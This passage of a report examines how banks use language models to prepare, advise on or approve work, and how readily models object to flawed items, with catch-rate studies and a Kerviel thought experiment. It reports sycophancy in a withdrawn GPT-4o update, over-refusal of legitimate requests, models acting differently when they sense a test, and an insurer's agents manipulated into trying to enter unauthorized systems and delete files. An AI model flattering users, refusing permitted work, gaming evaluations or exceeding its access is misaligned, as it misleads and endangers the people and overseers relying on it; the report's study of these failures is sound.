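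## Where do AI models already prepare, check or approve work?

Banks now use language models to prepare a lot of work that people then review. There is little public evidence of a model challenging a trader as Allfirst's back-office staff finally did. Adoption figures can overstate the change. TechInformed cites a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of industry respondents were adopting AI agents, but more than half of those (29% of all industry respondents) were still running pilots. The 52% figure also does not distinguish agents that answer customers' questions from those that resolve mismatches between trade records.

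A model's role depends on what a person still does after the model has finished. The earlier example of a missing confirmation for a €10 million trade shows the main possible roles.

| Role of the model | What the model does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer | Gathers the ticket, the emails and the trader's explanation, and writes a summary | Reads the summary and decides whether to close the break |
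| Adviser | Marks the explanation as doubtful, or recommends closing the break | Decides, with the model's opinion in view |
| Reviewer with human sampling | Closes the break | Checks some of the closed breaks afterwards |
| Sole approver | Closes the break | Nothing, unless the problem turns up somewhere else |

### Models that prepare the file

In its June 2026 draft, the FSB described a medium-sized commercial bank that uses an "AI Approver Assistant" for loans to small and medium-sized businesses. Despite its name, the assistant prepares material that the bank's credit approvers use. It extracts figures from applicants' financial documents, drafts the written case for the loan and points out possible risks. The time needed for a preliminary proposal fell from more than a day to 15 minutes.

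The assistant extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy, so up to a fifth of the data may have been wrong. The FSB did not say whether the bank counted single figures or whole documents. If it counted figures, and errors were independent, a proposal with 20 figures would have about a 1% chance of being error-free at 80% accuracy (0.8^20). An approver relying on the proposal would have to check every figure against the applicant's documents, which would use up some of the time saved.

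The bank also found that the assistant matched manual review at spotting inconsistent data and possible fraud in all its test cases. This is the most relevant result for using a model as a reviewer, but the FSB did not report how many cases there were or what share of the problems the human reviewers caught. If they caught only 25%, the assistant could match them and still miss most of the problems.

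A large international bank uses an agent to propose fraud detection rules. The agent looks for new patterns in card payments, online payments and customers' activity, assesses how serious they are and drafts a rule to intercept them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The FSB credited it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year from a year earlier.

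That is a good result, though other changes could have contributed to it. We also can't infer much from it about the analysts' review, because the FSB did not report how many proposed rules the analysts rejected. One careless approval could affect a very large number of payments. But a bad card fraud rule usually comes to light because customers complain when the bank blocks honest payments or misses fraudulent ones, whereas nobody outside the bank complains about a fictitious trade.

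Some medium-sized and large institutions use generative AI in money-laundering investigations to combine information from several sources and write an account of what may have happened. The FSB reported large time savings and more consistent reports. But an investigator who starts from the AI's finished account is primed by it when checking the case, and consistent reports could all leave out the same fact.

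### Trade accounting at Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs, the American investment bank, has the documented project closest to the controls that failed at Société Générale and UBS. OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic’s AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles* summarizes a February 2026 interview with Marco Argenti, the bank's chief information officer. Anthropic engineers had spent six months inside the bank, helping to build agents that account for trades and vet new clients. Argenti described the work as early-stage and expected to launch the agents soon.

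Argenti explained in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* that rule-based software already handles most of this work, but some items don't fit the rules. At 100 million transactions a day, a 1% exception rate would leave a million such items. Argenti wants the agents to reason about them, making what he called "micro decisions within boundaries." When vetting a client, for example, an agent might decide whether the bank needs another document, or whether a spouse who owns part of a company needs a separate check.

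Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described a different division of labor to American Banker, in which the model extracts and compares data from ledgers, confirmations and bank statements while people concentrate on the exceptions and make the final decisions. The difference matters because Kerviel's and Adoboli's false trades also surfaced as exceptions. A model's mistakes in matching are fairly easy to find, since a program can compare a settlement amount with the ledger. A model that also judges why two records disagree is doing the part of the job in which the human staff failed with those trades.

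Goldman keeps people in the process, so the agents mainly prepare work. But some of their small decisions are already reviews. If an agent decides that a file needs no further documents, the person who opens the file may not realize there was a decision to make.

Argenti also argued against relying on human instinct, because criminals usually get into a company by tricking its people, and employees may be less alert after lunch or at the end of a shift. The trading frauds support him, since experienced staff repeatedly accepted weak stories. A model does not get tired, and it could compare a trader's explanation with every earlier one from the same trader. But it would have received the same forged emails, and Argenti's argument does not show that it would have doubted them. He favors combining people and software, which he expects to let the same staff handle five to ten times as many cases.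 Unless the agents remove most of the work in each case, staff will give each one much less attention.

Neither Argenti nor Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, gave an error rate for the agents. Pelosi acknowledged that no AI system can guarantee zero errors, but said Anthropic trains Claude, the model behind the agents, to point out when data is ambiguous or incomplete. Claude's outputs also cite their sources, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to the data. That would help the reviewer catch an invented figure, but it wouldn't show that a cited confirmation was forged.

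Another Goldman executive, Chris Churchman, was more doubtful. He runs Marquee, the bank's digital platform for institutional clients. According to *高盛的“AI实战”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, he argued that an answer with 90% of its facts right may be worthless, because the user doesn't know which 10% are wrong and has to check them all. He also thinks that a model cannot tell facts from guesses once both are in its working text, which seems hard to reconcile with Pelosi's assurance. Churchman's team wants every important statement in its own AI tool to be traceable to research, a trading desk's commentary or a repeatable calculation. When the article was published, only Goldman's staff could use the tool.

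### Models that advise a reviewer

Trade surveillance staff search orders, trades and messages for misconduct. Software has sent them alerts for years, and banks now want language models to produce better ones. Bloomberg's *Deutsche Bank, Goldman Look to AI to Flag Trader Misconduct* (2026) reported in February that Deutsche Bank was working with Google Cloud on a language model to spot anomalies in orders, trades and market moves. The bank was still developing the tool, so there were no results yet.

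Spending on AI has not yet solved the older problem of too many alerts. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Is Cutting Financial Risk Management Costs* (2026) describes a survey by the research company 1LoD, which found that more than 90% of institutions still worked with large volumes of alerts. False alarms remained their biggest surveillance problem and had not meaningfully decreased since 2024. Shield, which sells communications monitoring to financial firms, commissioned the survey and benefits if banks are unhappy with their existing tools. Even so, the finding is some evidence against the more optimistic claims of companies in this market.

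RegTech Analyst's *The truth about AI false positive reduction* warns banks to ask how a vendor arrived at a figure such as "99% accuracy," and how common misconduct was in the test data. If one trade in 1,000 is improper, software that never raises an alert would be 99.9% accurate. A tool that catches 99% of improper trades and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones would be 99% accurate, and in 100,000 trades it would raise 99 correct alerts and 999 false ones. The second tool is far more useful despite its lower accuracy, but its users would spend most of their time reviewing innocent trades.

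The FSB's credit examples have a similar gap. A large regional bank used machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data, to warn of small businesses in trouble. In 2022 the bank identified over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had difficulty paying. The FSB gave no false alarm rate, but it did report that over 80% of the borrowers identified as at risk avoided default after the bank stepped in. A healthy business flagged by mistake would also have avoided default, so false alarms would inflate that figure.

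Models can also advise on evidence that no employee could examine in time. One digital bank in the FSB's draft compares a customer's photograph with its whole database and looks for suspicious backgrounds that may link several accounts to the same fraudster. The comparison takes seconds and requires no skepticism, and the bank could not do it before. Asset managers use AI to help compliance staff review marketing material. The FSB reported that these checks were faster and more consistent, but not what share of problems they caught.

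Using AI to validate banks' quantitative models is more contentious. *Bot's job?*, an undated article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that some quants, the specialists who build and test these models, do not think AI can do this work, while supervisors have cautiously welcomed the technology. A language model might well have found the wrong divisor in JPMorgan's VaR spreadsheet, but that would not show that it could refuse to approve the VaR model while the trading office was pressing for approval.

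### Models that review or approve

Good public examples of a model reviewing work while a person samples its decisions are hard to find. The FSB suggested in its draft that people periodically spot-check generative AI output, but this doesn't show that banks do so. Macquarie's auto-explain rules came close to this arrangement but did not use a language model.

Surveillance and fraud tools also advise on some items and in effect approve others. Staff see the items the software flags but may never see the rest, so the software's decision on those may be the only one. The bank whose agent proposes fraud rules processes millions of payments a day and sends its customers thousands of warnings. Its staff could look at only a small fraction of those payments.

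Models come closest to approving work alone in consumer lending. According to the FSB, several banks use models to approve or decline requests for credit cards, car loans and higher credit lines. These are statistical models trained on data about past borrowers, not language models, and they have two advantages over a reviewer of trades. First, the bank makes many small decisions and learns within months or years which borrowers failed to pay, so it can measure the model's mistakes, at least among the people it approved. Second, applicants can't argue with the model. A false income figure might lead it to a wrong decision, but it has no way to receive a friendly explanation or a threat to resign.

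Banks have been more cautious with trading. The FSB found little evidence that anyone uses generative AI for fully autonomous trading. Firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders, which would make the model a preparer in the front office. There is no public evidence that any bank lets a language model give the second approval on a trade.

### Reviewing code

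Software development gives models more chances to check their own work. American Banker reports that at Goldman, a developer specifies what a program should do and which regulations it must meet. A coding agent writes the program and makes the first check by testing and validating it, and people review the code. A test is better evidence than a trader's story because it shows whether the program produces the expected result. But if the agent misinterprets the instructions, the test it writes may contain the same error, and the wrong program will pass.

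The FSB also lists code review among the tasks for which financial firms use generative AI. The published numbers mostly measure output. For example, one large insurer used AI to write six million lines of code in 2025, and about 80% of its developers had adopted the tool. Neither the FSB nor Goldman reported how many faults a model caught or missed in review.

Banks disagree about who should have AI coding tools. In November, PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reported that Goldman had restricted them largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, while BNY took a more open approach. Goldman's restriction keeps the tools mostly with employees who can judge the code themselves, which makes sense if the bank is counting on human review.

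### Successes, failures and missing figures

Most of the evidence comes from organizations with a reason to be positive. Banks want credit for their projects, vendors want customers, and the FSB drew its case studies from financial institutions that it did not name, so outsiders can't check them. RGP complained in its *Response to Consultation* that the draft illustrated the benefits of AI with detailed cases but covered the risks mostly in general bullet points. Andrew J. Devin, an independent respondent, similarly called the cases "adoption-focused" in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* and asked for one that would show what evidence a firm keeps of its decisions. He also wanted firms to test any AI that oversees another AI, since both may fail in the same way.

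The FSB's final report contains a less favorable case. DIGIT reports that a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found this before it could do any damage. A dishonest trader would also have a strong reason to manipulate an agent that checked his trades.

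No bank or regulator appears to have publicly traced a trading loss to an AI reviewer's approval. That is only weak evidence that such reviewers are safe. Few models seem to do this job, and Goldman was still building its trade accounting agents in February 2026. Hidden losses can also take years to come out, as Adoboli's did.

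## How readily do current models object to flawed work?

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate requires knowing which items are bad. Banks seldom know that about trades until much later, so the best measurements come from other work: feedback on student programs, research manuscripts and tests of grammar. In most of these experiments, models approved nearly all the good items and most of the bad ones. But several of the models are old, and human reviewers did not always do better.

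### Catch rates on three kinds of work

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on 366 faulty Python programs written by high school students. Each model wrote feedback to help the students fix their mistakes, then judged every piece of feedback, including its own, as valid or invalid. Human experts had labeled the feedback from six of the models, so the researchers could check the judgments of that feedback.

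About 7.5% of the labeled feedback was invalid, because it suggested a wrong correction or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Most of the models rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (their catch rate) and less than 4% of the valid feedback (their false alarm rate), much like the weaker of the two invented reviewers described earlier.

Overall accuracy would hide the problem, as in the earlier example of trade alerts. A model that caught 25% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 4% of the valid feedback would be right about 91% of the time, less often than a program that approved everything (92.5%).

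Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro objected more readily. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback, more than any other model. At those rates, nearly four in five of its objections would be mistaken.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested whether models notice that a document contradicts itself. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Some errors changed a number in the abstract so it no longer matched the results, while others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a figure. The evidence against each error stayed in the manuscript. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review.

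The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error. Pixtral-Large caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant when the stated p-value was too high. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. Alharbi used Pixtral-Large to judge whether each review had found the error, so the model was also grading its own reviews. A human check of 63 of these judgments agreed with 92.1% of them.

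A catch rate of 12.1% is poor, but human reviewers can do worse. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, could find certain flaws in that experiment. The errors differed from Alharbi's, so the catch rates aren't directly comparable, but a bank shouldn't assume that its human reviewers would catch most errors.

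Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, compared newer models directly with people, using grammar tests made up of pairs of sentences. The test's authors intended only one sentence in each pair to be acceptable. Native speakers sometimes disagree with the authors, and Tang and Qu counted a pair as bad if no more than half of the human judges chose the intended sentence. They found 19 bad pairs among 348 in English and 112 among 1,693 in Quebec French. A bad pair was not necessarily an error, since dialects differ.

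The authors asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose the better sentence in each pair. Choosing the sentence the authors thought unacceptable counted as an objection. None of the three was its developer's strongest model at the time.

| Work reviewed | Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on programs | Most of 14 models | Under 25% | Under 4% |
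| Feedback on programs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 16.2% |
| Manuscripts with planted errors | Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large | 12.1% | Not reported |
| English sentence pairs | GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9–20% | 1–3% |
| English sentence pairs | One human judge | 47% | About 11% over both languages |
| French sentence pairs | The same three models | 38–46% | 5–7% |
| French sentence pairs | One human judge | 50% | About 11% over both languages |

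In English, the human judge caught at least twice as many bad pairs as any of the models, partly because the judge objected more often to good and bad pairs alike. The English result is also uncertain because there were only 19 bad pairs. In French, the models caught nearly as many bad pairs as the human judge, with about half the false alarms. They scored higher than one human judge, but not a panel of three, on a measure that combines the catch rate with the share of objections that are correct.

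### Which work the models prefer

A reviewer who rarely rejects anything could still help by ranking items so that people can look at the worst ones first. Alharbi's models also ranked manuscripts poorly. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 out of 10 to manuscripts the conference clearly rejected and 6.8 to those it clearly accepted. When the two models read only the text, their averages for every group were between 7.0 and 7.2.

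The reviews were more lenient when the models also received the figures, with higher scores and a lower catch rate. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had never received. Alharbi then had Qwen2.5-VL act as an editor, deciding on each paper after reading the manuscript and the reviews. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as simply accepting every paper with an average review score of at least 6.

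Not every model gives such uniform scores. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a review system on DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. They first tested it on 100 conference papers, half of which the conference had accepted. Its scores correctly predicted the decision for 73.7% of the papers, whereas approving every paper would have been right for half.

Li and colleagues then compared 100 human papers with papers that other DeepSeek models had written on the same topics. The reviewer scored the model-written paper higher in 66% of pairs and the human paper higher in 26%. Human readers did not share this preference. The researchers attributed the reviewer's preference partly to style, since it favored the concise, varied and complex prose that language models tend to write.

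The model-written papers also contained invented results, because running real experiments would have taken too long and the researchers had the writing system predict the results instead. The reviewer, which had no way to run the experiments itself, therefore preferred well-written papers with invented evidence to papers about real work.

The reviewer could also be harsh, but often about the wrong things. Even after several rounds of revision, it gave low scores to some human-written papers that discussed subjects such as risk and fairness, though human readers considered them valuable. A model with the same bias might rate a trader's confident account above a risk analyst's warning about it.

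Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models defer to status. Alharbi showed the models the same manuscripts with no authors' names, with prestigious affiliations and with obscure ones. Qwen2.5-VL's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively, and neither model became better or worse at finding errors. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did find an effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, using data from December 2024 to February 2025. Showing the model an author's identity cut its recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. The model also gave lower quality scores to papers from less prestigious universities.

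Howell and colleagues used ten papers that a leading journal had already published, so most rejections were probably false alarms. Their result therefore can't show whether a famous name makes a model overlook a real error, which Alharbi tested directly. However, Alharbi invented the obscure institutions, while Howell and colleagues used real universities that the model could have learned prejudices about.

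A bank could hide the trader's name from a model to prevent this kind of deference. But that would also hide the fact that most of the breaks came from one person, which was an important warning at Macquarie. Ordinary software could count each trader's breaks and give the model the total without the name.

### Three causes of a low catch rate

A model can approve flawed work because it is trying to please someone, because it misses the error, or because it tends to approve when it has no strong reason to object. These causes need different remedies. For example, telling a model to be stricter won't help much if it can't recognize the error.

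Tang and Qu's main test is good evidence that models sometimes fail to see what people see. They didn't tell the models which sentence the test's authors had intended, so the models could not defer to the authors' choice. The models still sided with the authors on most of the pairs that human judges rejected. In the student feedback experiment, about a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 models, which also suggests that some errors are hard for models to recognize.

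Alharbi's experiment suggests that the models lean toward approval. When the prompt told them to cross-check the manuscript, they found almost twice as many errors, so they were able to find the additional errors during an ordinary review but had not looked for them. Scores of about 7 for both good and bad papers fit the same explanation.

These results are harder to blame on sycophancy. Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness bias," by which they mean only a high rate of accepting valid items and a low rate of rejecting invalid ones. They did not show that the models were trying to please anyone. Their prompt did attribute the feedback to a teaching assistant and include the assistant's corrected program, which made this a primed check, but it also warned that the feedback might be invalid.

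These three experiments are a weak test of sycophancy because nobody argued with the models or expressed disappointment at an objection. Sycophancy is most likely to matter when the preparer can talk to the reviewer.

### How training can reward agreement

The preference models that stand in for human raters learn from people's choices between two replies, and they give each reply a score, *r*. A common formula for the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

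1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If raters choose a pleasing but wrong reply over an unwelcome correct one 60% of the time, the preference model will learn to score the pleasing reply about 0.4 higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. Training will then move the language model toward the pleasing reply, even if no rater wants a dishonest model.

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows what can happen when a developer combines several rewards. Georgetown Law quotes the company's explanation that the new reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." An invented example shows how. A correct objection earns 1 point for accuracy and a thumbs-up from 40% of users, while a mistaken agreement earns nothing for accuracy and a thumbs-up from 80%. If accuracy has weight *w* and user ratings have weight 1 − *w*, then

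- the objection scores *w* + 0.4(1 − *w*);
- the agreement scores 0.8(1 − *w*).

The objection wins only if *w*, the weight on accuracy, is more than about 29%. A developer who lowers that weight from 40% to 20% reverses the result, even though users' tastes and the facts stay the same.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had no evaluation before release that specifically tracked sycophancy, so its other tests could show good results while the model became more agreeable.

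OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* listed remedies including changes to the model's training and standing instructions, and more user testing before release. Georgetown Law noted that by July 2025 the company had published only general summaries of its fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell how much each one had helped.

Newer models appear to be less sycophantic. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that Tang and Qu tested, except for "wet blanket" responses, which go too far the other way. The comparison supports the idea that developers can train models to be less sycophantic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that training because the models differ in many other ways. It also doesn't show how many more bad items Sonnet 5 would catch.

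Anthropic's tests of harmful requests show how hard it is to reduce missed objections and unwarranted ones at the same time. Refusing a request differs from rejecting someone's work, but both require a model to object to the right things. In cybersecurity tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when working as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model tested but refused malicious requests least often. Similarly, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests about sensitive topics but responded badly to some harmful ones more often than other recent Claude models.

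Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioral audit, its broadest test of whether a model behaves as intended. The audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). The result is encouraging, but a bank can't tell from good conduct in simulations how often the model would catch false trades.

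Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little idea of whether this awareness made the model's behavior look better or worse, or by how much. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, it will catch more flaws in tests than in real work.

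### Instructions to verify and separate ratings

Changing the instructions is the easiest way to raise a catch rate, and it requires no new training. Combining several models takes more resources. Catch rates rose in these experiments, but the models still missed most of the bad items in the manuscripts and the student feedback.

| Method | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify, manuscripts | From 12.1% to 22.2% | Not reported |
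| Separate ratings, English pairs | From 9–20% to 38–52% | From 1–3% to 7–17% |
| Separate ratings, French pairs | From 38–46% to 68–75% | From 5–7% to 20–26% |
| Veto by any 4 of 14 models, student feedback | From 19.2% with a majority vote to 30.9% | 4.5% with the veto |

Alharbi told the models to compare numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, and claims about figures with the images. Those checks closely matched the errors Alharbi had planted, so an instruction that didn't name the right check might help less, and a bank can't list every trick a trader might invent. Without a false alarm rate, we also can't tell how much of the gain came from better checking and how much from raising more objections of every kind.

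Tang and Qu also asked the models to rate each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing the other sentence in the pair. They counted an objection whenever the intended sentence did not score higher, so a model that rated the two equally was counted as objecting. In the first test, a model with no preference had to choose one of the sentences and usually chose the intended one, so the pair passed.

The new rule caught many more bad pairs but also raised many more false alarms. Suppose a bank used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review 10,000 items, 100 of them bad, and got the same rates as in English. Switching from choosing to rating would catch 32 more bad items and produce about 1,260 more false alarms, or roughly 40 for each extra bad item caught. That might be worthwhile if each bad item could hide a billion-dollar position and a phone call could settle each false alarm, but it wouldn't be if the staff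 were so overwhelmed that they stopped reading the alerts.

The researchers also showed the models the intended answer and asked whether native speakers would agree with it. This primed check caught 28–40% of the bad English pairs, more than the first test, but a smaller share of the objections were correct. Seeing the answer did not automatically make the models more agreeable. Asking directly whether other people would dispute it may have mattered more.

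### A panel with a minority veto

A bank could also ask several models to review each item. But if the models tend to approve flawed work, flawed items will usually pass a majority vote. Jain and colleagues found that with 14 models, rejecting an item whenever at least four objected worked better than a majority vote.

The improvement was smaller than one might expect. If each model independently caught 25% of bad items and wrongly rejected 4% of good ones, at least four would object to about 48% of the bad items and 0.2% of the good ones. The actual rates were 30.9% and 4.5%, partly because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

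Requiring fewer votes for a veto would catch more invalid items. But the 14 models unanimously approved about a quarter of the invalid items, so even a rule that let any single model reject an item could catch at most about three quarters of them. That rule could also reject up to about 42% of the valid items, because the models unanimously accepted only about 58% of those.

The best threshold depends on the models and the work. The researchers chose four votes using items that people had already labeled, and a bank would need its own labeled items to choose well. The models failed to give a usable answer about 10% of the time, which made the majority vote much less accurate but hardly affected the veto.

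### Correcting the total from a human-labeled sample

Jain and colleagues had a different use for human labels: they estimated how agreeable each model was and corrected for it. If *g* is the true share of good items, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, a model will approve this share of the items:

*P* = *g*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *g*)(1 − *c*)

A bank that knows *P*, *c* and *f* can solve the equation for *g*:

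*g* = (*P* − 1 + *c*) / (*c* − *f*)

For example, suppose a model catches 25% of bad items, wrongly rejects 4% of good ones and approves 94% of all items. The equation gives the share of bad items as about 9.5%, which is higher than the model's 6% rejection rate would suggest.

The researchers fitted this equation to the judgments of all 14 models at once. With no human labels, their estimate of the share of valid feedback was off by up to 15.8 percentage points. With human labels for one writing model's feedback, the estimate was about as accurate as the best panel's. With labels for five models' feedback, the largest error fell to 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the minority veto. Labeling the feedback from five models took people about 200 hours.

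This method corrects the total but not the individual decisions, so the catch rate and false alarm rate stay the same. A bank could learn that 9.5% of its closed breaks deserved more investigation without learning which ones. That could still be a reason to check more of them, or to stop using a model for the task if it misses too much.

The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the approval rate when a model can barely tell good items from bad. In the example, if the model approved 95% of items instead of 94%, the estimated bad share would fall from 9.5% to about 4.8%. The method also assumes that each model's catch rate stays the same no matter who prepared the work. A trader who learns which explanations a model accepts would lower its catch rate, and a correction based on last year's cases would not account for the drop.

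### Model help for human reviewers

Human reviewers could also use models while still making the decision themselves. Kim and colleagues tested this in a randomized experiment at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference that received 24,661 submissions. For a subset of papers and reviewers, they randomly assigned one of two policies. One banned language models. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper or draft the review.

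The choice of policy barely affected decisions. The acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews written under the more permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer and received slightly higher ratings from the senior reviewers who oversaw them.

That is some evidence that limited help does not make human reviewers noticeably more lenient or more severe. The experiment did not measure catch rates, so it does not show whether they caught more errors. The contrast between the policies was also weaker than planned, because 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one use that it prohibited.

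Models can also comment on reviewers' work. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier randomized study of more than 20,000 conference reviews, in which 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. Blinded evaluators found the revised reviews more informative. A model in this role at a bank could flag an explanation that lacks evidence before the clerk closes the break, though it would still have to detect the missing evidence.

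### From manuscripts to traders' explanations

Catch rates would probably be higher with the best models of late 2026, at least for errors that are visible in the text. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A model that can do that should be able to notice, if it compares them, that a number in an abstract differs from the one in a table.

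Models may improve more slowly at judging which problems matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated" about novelty and the relative importance of technical details. The exercise was in biology, but the weakness could also be serious in a bank, where someone reviewing thousands of breaks has to tell a harmless booking error from the one that hides a position.

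Alharbi made sure that each manuscript contained the information needed to expose the planted error, but the evidence of a fraudulent trade may lie outside the trader's explanation. Kerviel's explanations did sometimes contain contradictions. Agent 3 didn't understand that Kerviel's account of "the give up of puts made late" made no sense, though a model with a good knowledge of finance might have. But careful reading can't expose a coherent story backed by good forgeries, so the reviewer would still have to contact the counterparty.

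Neither the students whose programs Jain and colleagues used nor the people who wrote the grammar tests were trying to deceive anyone. A rogue trader, by contrast, learns from every approval, as Klein did when he kept his false trades below the $50,000 threshold. Fraud is also much rarer than the bad items in these experiments, so a bank would have more false alarms for each fraud it caught, even if a model's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

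The experiments may also understate what models can do, because a bank could give a model reviewer tools that the tested models lacked. With access to confirmations, exchange records and the trader's past explanations, a model could look for evidence instead of judging a single text. It could make the same check on every break, including the small ones that a human reviewer would skip.

Finally, challenge includes refusing approval until evidence arrives, which often means refusing more than once. Most of these experiments ended with the model's first verdict. Li and colleagues had simulated authors reply to criticism before the reviewers gave their final scores, but the same model played both roles. The simulated authors also did not apply the kind of pressure Rusnak did when he threatened to resign over the back office's insistence on telephoning the banks.

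## What breaks when an agreeable model takes the reviewer's place?

Dual control needs a second person who catches what the first one missed. Risk sign-off needs a reviewer who will stand by a refusal when the desk pushes back. Desk supervision needs a manager who notices when a trader's results don't fit the trader's job. An agreeable model could fail at all three, and the bank's records would still show a second approval, a completed risk review and an answered query.

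### A thought experiment: the Baader alert

Suppose a language model had handled the alert about Kerviel's eight false trades with Baader in January 2008, and the questions that followed. Nobody has run this experiment. Assume the model could read the bank's records and write to Kerviel but could not contact other banks.

According to Société Générale, the alert warned the two employees of a very high exposure but gave no amount, and nobody checked it. A model with access to the risk system would have had one advantage, because it could have found the figure, €2.3 billion, at once, but it would then have had to deal with Kerviel.

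| Date | What the model would see | Agreeable model | Careful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | Kerviel writes about late puts (options to sell), but the records show forwards (agreements to trade later at a set price) | Accepts the explanation and waits for him to rebook the trades | Asks why the two don't match |
| January 9–10 | Kerviel cancels the trades and the exposure disappears | Closes the alert | Closes it too, unless it still insists on an explanation |
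| January 16 | Term sheets, which summarize a trade's terms, match the canceled trades | Accepts them | Finds no discrepancy |
| January 17 | Kerviel names a different bank as the counterparty | Accepts the correction | Notices that the story has changed, but can't tell which version is true |

A skeptical reviewer could first have changed the outcome on January 9. Once Kerviel canceled the trades, a model assigned to clear alerts would have had nothing left to clear. A reviewer who still wanted to know what the trades had been might have exposed him ten days earlier, while he was still buying futures.

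On January 3, an employee checked Kerviel's paperwork closely and found that the buyer and seller were reversed from what the trading system showed. Staff resolved the discrepancy, which left two false records that matched. By January 16, careful reading was no longer enough, because the term sheets were forged. Only outside evidence, such as the later telephone call to the supposed counterparty, could show whether the records were true.

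A model that helpfully explained every objection would also show a dishonest trader what to change in the next attempt. Kerviel changed his story on January 17 after learning that the capital figure was so high because the bank had no collateral agreement with Baader, meaning the two firms had not arranged to post security against losses. He then named a bank that brought the figure down from about €3 billion to €390 million.

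### Dual control: when both reviewers miss the same items

The value of a second approval depends on whether the two reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose each misses a share *q* of the bad items, and their misses have correlation *r*. The correlation is 0 if one reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same items. The share of bad items that both miss is

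*q*² + *r*·*q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the share that two independent reviewers would both miss. The second is the extra share that gets through because the actual reviewers make the same mistakes.

| Each reviewer misses | Both miss, *r* = 0 | Both miss, *r* = 0.5 | Both miss, *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 75% | 56% | 66% | 75% |

If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad items, a correlation of 0.5 between their misses triples the number that get past both. The proportional increase is larger for better reviewers. Many of the models in the student feedback experiment missed roughly 75% of invalid items. At that rate, most bad items get past both reviewers even if their misses are independent.

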